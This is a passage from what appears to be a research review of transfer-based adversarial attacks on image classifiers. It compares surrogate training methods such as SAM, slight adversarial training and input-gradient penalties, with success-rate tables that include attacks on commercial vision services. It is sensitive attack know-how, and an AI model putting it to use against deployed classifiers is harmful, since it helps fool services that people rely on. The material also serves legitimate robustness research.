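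SAM may have been too weak on ImageNette, where its radius ρ was the smallest of the five tried. The ImageNette targets were also harder to fool. At 8/255, the ordinary surrogate fooled them on only 18% to 43% of images, compared with 71% to 93% for the CIFAR-10 targets. Even within ImageNette, SAM transfers better than slight adversarial training to the two easier targets, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, and worse to the two harder ones, MobileNetV2 and Xception. SAM may therefore help most against targets that already have a lot in common with the surrogate.

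### SAM on full ImageNet

The best evidence for that idea comes from *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023), which compared SAM with slight adversarial training on ResNet-50 surrogates. For ImageNet, they used the slightly robust network from Springer and colleagues' study, trained with a perturbation budget of 0.1, and for CIFAR-10 they trained their own with a budget of 0.025. They gave SAM a radius several times the usual 0.05, which improved transfer even though it slightly lowered the surrogate's ImageNet accuracy.

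The table shows untargeted success rates (%), averaged over the targets, and training cost as a multiple of ordinary training.

| Training of the surrogate | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 | ImageNet cost | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 17.8 | 35.4 | 1 | 56.1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 8.6 | 20.0 | 38.2 | 0.77 | 70.2 | 0.36 |
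| Slight adversarial training | 17.9 | 49.7 | 76.6 | 4 | 62.5 | 8 |
| SAM with a large radius | 25.2 | 48.8 | 69.0 | 2 | 85.5 | 2 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM does far better than slight adversarial training with a quarter of the training compute. On ImageNet, SAM leads at an attack budget of 2/255, is about level at 4/255 and trails by nearly 8 points at 8/255. An independent study found the same pattern on ImageNette, where slight adversarial training also improved relative to SAM as the attack budget grew.

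The averages hide a large difference between targets. At 4/255, SAM wins on VGG19 and on the four targets from the ResNet family, by 6 to 10 points. Slight adversarial training wins on the other five, and by much more on some of them:

| ImageNet target | Ordinary | Slight adversarial training | SAM with a large radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.5 | 76.3 | 85.7 |
| VGG19 | 16.2 | 48.1 | 58.2 |
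| DenseNet-201 | 16.4 | 59.0 | 55.6 |
| Inception v3 | 8.0 | 40.8 | 20.5 |
| ViT-B | 1.8 | 17.4 | 4.0 |
| Swin-S | 3.3 | 16.8 | 8.2 |

When the target is unknown, this matters more than the averages, which depend on how many of the targets are related to ResNet-50. SAM and slight adversarial training evidently aren't interchangeable.

If anything, the comparison favours SAM, because Gubri and colleagues tuned SAM's radius for transfer on a separate set of targets but took the adversarial training budget from Springer and colleagues, who had chosen it for targeted attacks with much larger perturbations. A version of SAM that adapts the radius to the scale of the weights did a little better than slight adversarial training at 4/255, with 53.1% on ImageNet, and also needed twice the computation of ordinary training. Another version, which takes the extra uphill step in only one update out of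 five, reached 34.9% with 1.23 times the computation.

The shared-features account could explain the advantage on distant targets. If slight adversarial training makes a network respond to larger patterns that most networks use, it should help most where the ordinary surrogate and the target have little in common. But smoothness could also explain the difference, because SAM probably smooths the loss with respect to the image less than adversarial training does. On ImageNette, the input penalties did well on MobileNetV2 and Xception, the same hard targets on which slight adversarial training beat SAM. This suggests the advantage comes from reducing sensitivity to the image, by whatever method. A better test would be to train a ResNet-50 with an input penalty on all of ImageNet and use it to attack transformers.

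### Stopping training early

An attacker can also improve a surrogate by training it less. Earlier researchers had proposed that this works because a network learns robust features before non-robust ones. A network taken from the middle of training should then rely more on robust features, much like a slightly robust network.

Gubri and colleagues tested this using datasets from Ilyas and colleagues, one altered to contain mostly robust features and another mostly non-robust ones. If the account were right, a surrogate trained on non-robust features should keep improving as training continued. Instead, transfer from surrogates trained on either kind of feature peaked at around the same time and then declined. An early-stopped surrogate was also best against targets trained on either kind. Early stopping therefore doesn't seem to work by favouring robust features, so at least one way of improving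 a surrogate needs a different explanation.

They link it to sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in the weights. Transfer peaked just after they cut the learning rate, when sharpness dropped abruptly, then fell as training continued and sharpness slowly rose. When they moved the cut to another epoch, the peak moved with it. Sharpness in this sense differs from the smoothness in Zhang and colleagues' theory, which concerns changes to the image. Stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps the weights small, generally failed to improve transfer, so not all regularisation gives the gain.

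Early stopping is a poor substitute for slight adversarial training on ImageNet, where it adds 2 points at 4/255, compared with 32. On CIFAR-10, it beats slight adversarial training by 8 points with less than a twentieth of the computation. But Gubri and colleagues chose the stopping point by measuring transfer to a separate set of models, so an attacker would need some models to stand in for the targets to do the same.

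### Smoothing the attack instead of the surrogate

Gubri and colleagues ran variance tuning, an attack that averages the surrogate's gradient over nearby images, on their ordinary ResNet-50. It raised average success on ImageNet from 17.8% to 24.9% at 4/255 and from 35.4% to 43.0% at 8/255, about a fifth of the gain from the slightly robust surrogate in each case. If smoothness explained the whole gain from slight adversarial training, this averaging should have recovered most of it.

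This is evidence against smoothness as the sole cause, but it is not conclusive. An attacker can sample only a limited number of neighbours, and the average over them may be a poor estimate for an image with 150,528 values. The method also does better with larger perturbations. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which allows perturbations of up to 16/255, adding variance tuning to a momentum attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 raised success against a vision transformer from 14.5% to 31.9%, and against VGG-16 from 57.9% to 70.8%.

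Gubri and colleagues found that randomly resizing the image before each gradient computation worked better than variance tuning. With resizing, attacks from the ordinary surrogate had a 47.0% success rate at 4/255, close to the 49.7% of a plain attack from the slightly robust one. The results were again much further apart on transformers, where resizing fooled ViT-B on 5.7% of images, compared with 17.4% for the slightly robust surrogate.

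A newer approach adjusts the surrogate during the attack. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) reports that about ten steps of weight adjustment give the attack a smoother loss to follow than the fixed pretrained surrogate does. The adjustment was especially useful against transformers and other architectures unlike the surrogate. So smoothing may help against these targets too, if it changes the network as well as the attack. But the fullest comparisons with slight adversarial training still seem to be the two from 2023.

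### Whether the gains add up

A better surrogate usually helps even when the attack is already strong, as Springer and colleagues also found. Gubri and colleagues combined SAM with nine attack techniques, and SAM raised the average success rate of every one on ImageNet, by 0.4 to 35.5 points. With random resizing at 4/255, for example, SAM raised success from 47.0% to 72.5%. SAM with random resizing averaged 16.6% on the two transformers, about the same as a plain attack on the slightly robust surrogate (17.1%).

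SAM also improves transformer surrogates. In a test by Zhang and colleagues at 16/255, untargeted attacks on six convolutional targets succeeded on average 38.9% of the time when made with a standard ViT-B/16 and 60.6% when made with one trained with SAM. Adding momentum and random resizing to the attacks raised the averages to 66.9% and 88.0%. SAM was not the only difference between the two networks, since the standard one had been pretrained on a larger dataset and fine-tuned with strong augmentation, which tends to make surrogates worse.

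Some combinations of training methods reduce transfer. LGV collects several versions of the surrogate during extra training and attacks them together. Zhang and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 surrogates at 4/255. When they started from a SAM-trained surrogate and continued with ordinary training, success against VGG-16 fell from 65.0% to 57.2%, even though the attack used several models instead of one. When they continued with SAM, success rose to 69.5%. The ordinary training presumably undid SAM's effect. Fine-tuning a slightly robust surrogate without further adversarial training may reduce transfer in the same way.

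Ensembles offer another way to combine methods, and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* gives a theoretical reason to include different kinds of surrogate. Its bound on an adversarial example's expected failure on unseen targets is

max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of R(x′ + e) + D/c₁ + c₂r + a sampling error

x′ is the adversarial example, and R is its average failure on the chosen surrogates. The first term is small if the example still fools them after any small shift e. D measures how differently the surrogates and the unseen targets respond to examples that succeed on the surrogates. r limits how badly those examples may do on the surrogates, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. These terms resemble the two factors in Zhang and colleagues' account, except that the flatness is around the adversarial example instead of the original image. An attacker can't measure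 D without the targets, so choosing surrogates with different weaknesses is meant to reduce it indirectly.

An ensemble of surrogates can pair an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was more useful as the second model than a vision transformer when the targets were VGG-16 and DenseNet-201, but those two models differ in architecture as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. A better test would compare ensembles in which the second model is always a ResNet-50, trained with an input penalty, with SAM, or adversarially.

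### Commercial services

Zhang and colleagues also tested the ImageNette surrogates from the other methods on the three commercial services. The table gives success rates (%) averaged over the services, with a training budget of 1 for slight adversarial training.

| Training of the surrogate | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.3 | 39.8 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
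| Slight adversarial training | 27.6 | 55.7 | 14.4 | 24.9 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 35.0 | 56.5 | 16.7 | 25.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 34.8 | 54.3 | 17.3 | 23.1 |
| SAM | 27.9 | 47.9 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| SAM with input-gradient regularisation | 40.3 | 61.9 | 18.6 | 27.4 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 35.1 | 52.1 | 17.5 | 22.3 |

At 16/255, slight adversarial training and the two input penalties are within about 2 points of one another, and SAM alone is clearly worse. At 8/255, the input penalties do best. Slight adversarial training and input-gradient regularisation have similar formulas, so their similar results at 16/255 are to be expected.

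Adding SAM to input-gradient regularisation gives the best average in every column. Adding it to Jacobian regularisation, the best combination on CIFAR-10, gives no clear benefit on these services and slightly lowers success at 16/255. An attacker who chose a surrogate by its CIFAR-10 results would therefore have picked a weaker combination.

An ImageNet attacker may not need to train a surrogate, because the slightly robust ResNet-50 and Gubri and colleagues' SAM surrogates are both public. Running the same attack on each takes far less compute than training either.
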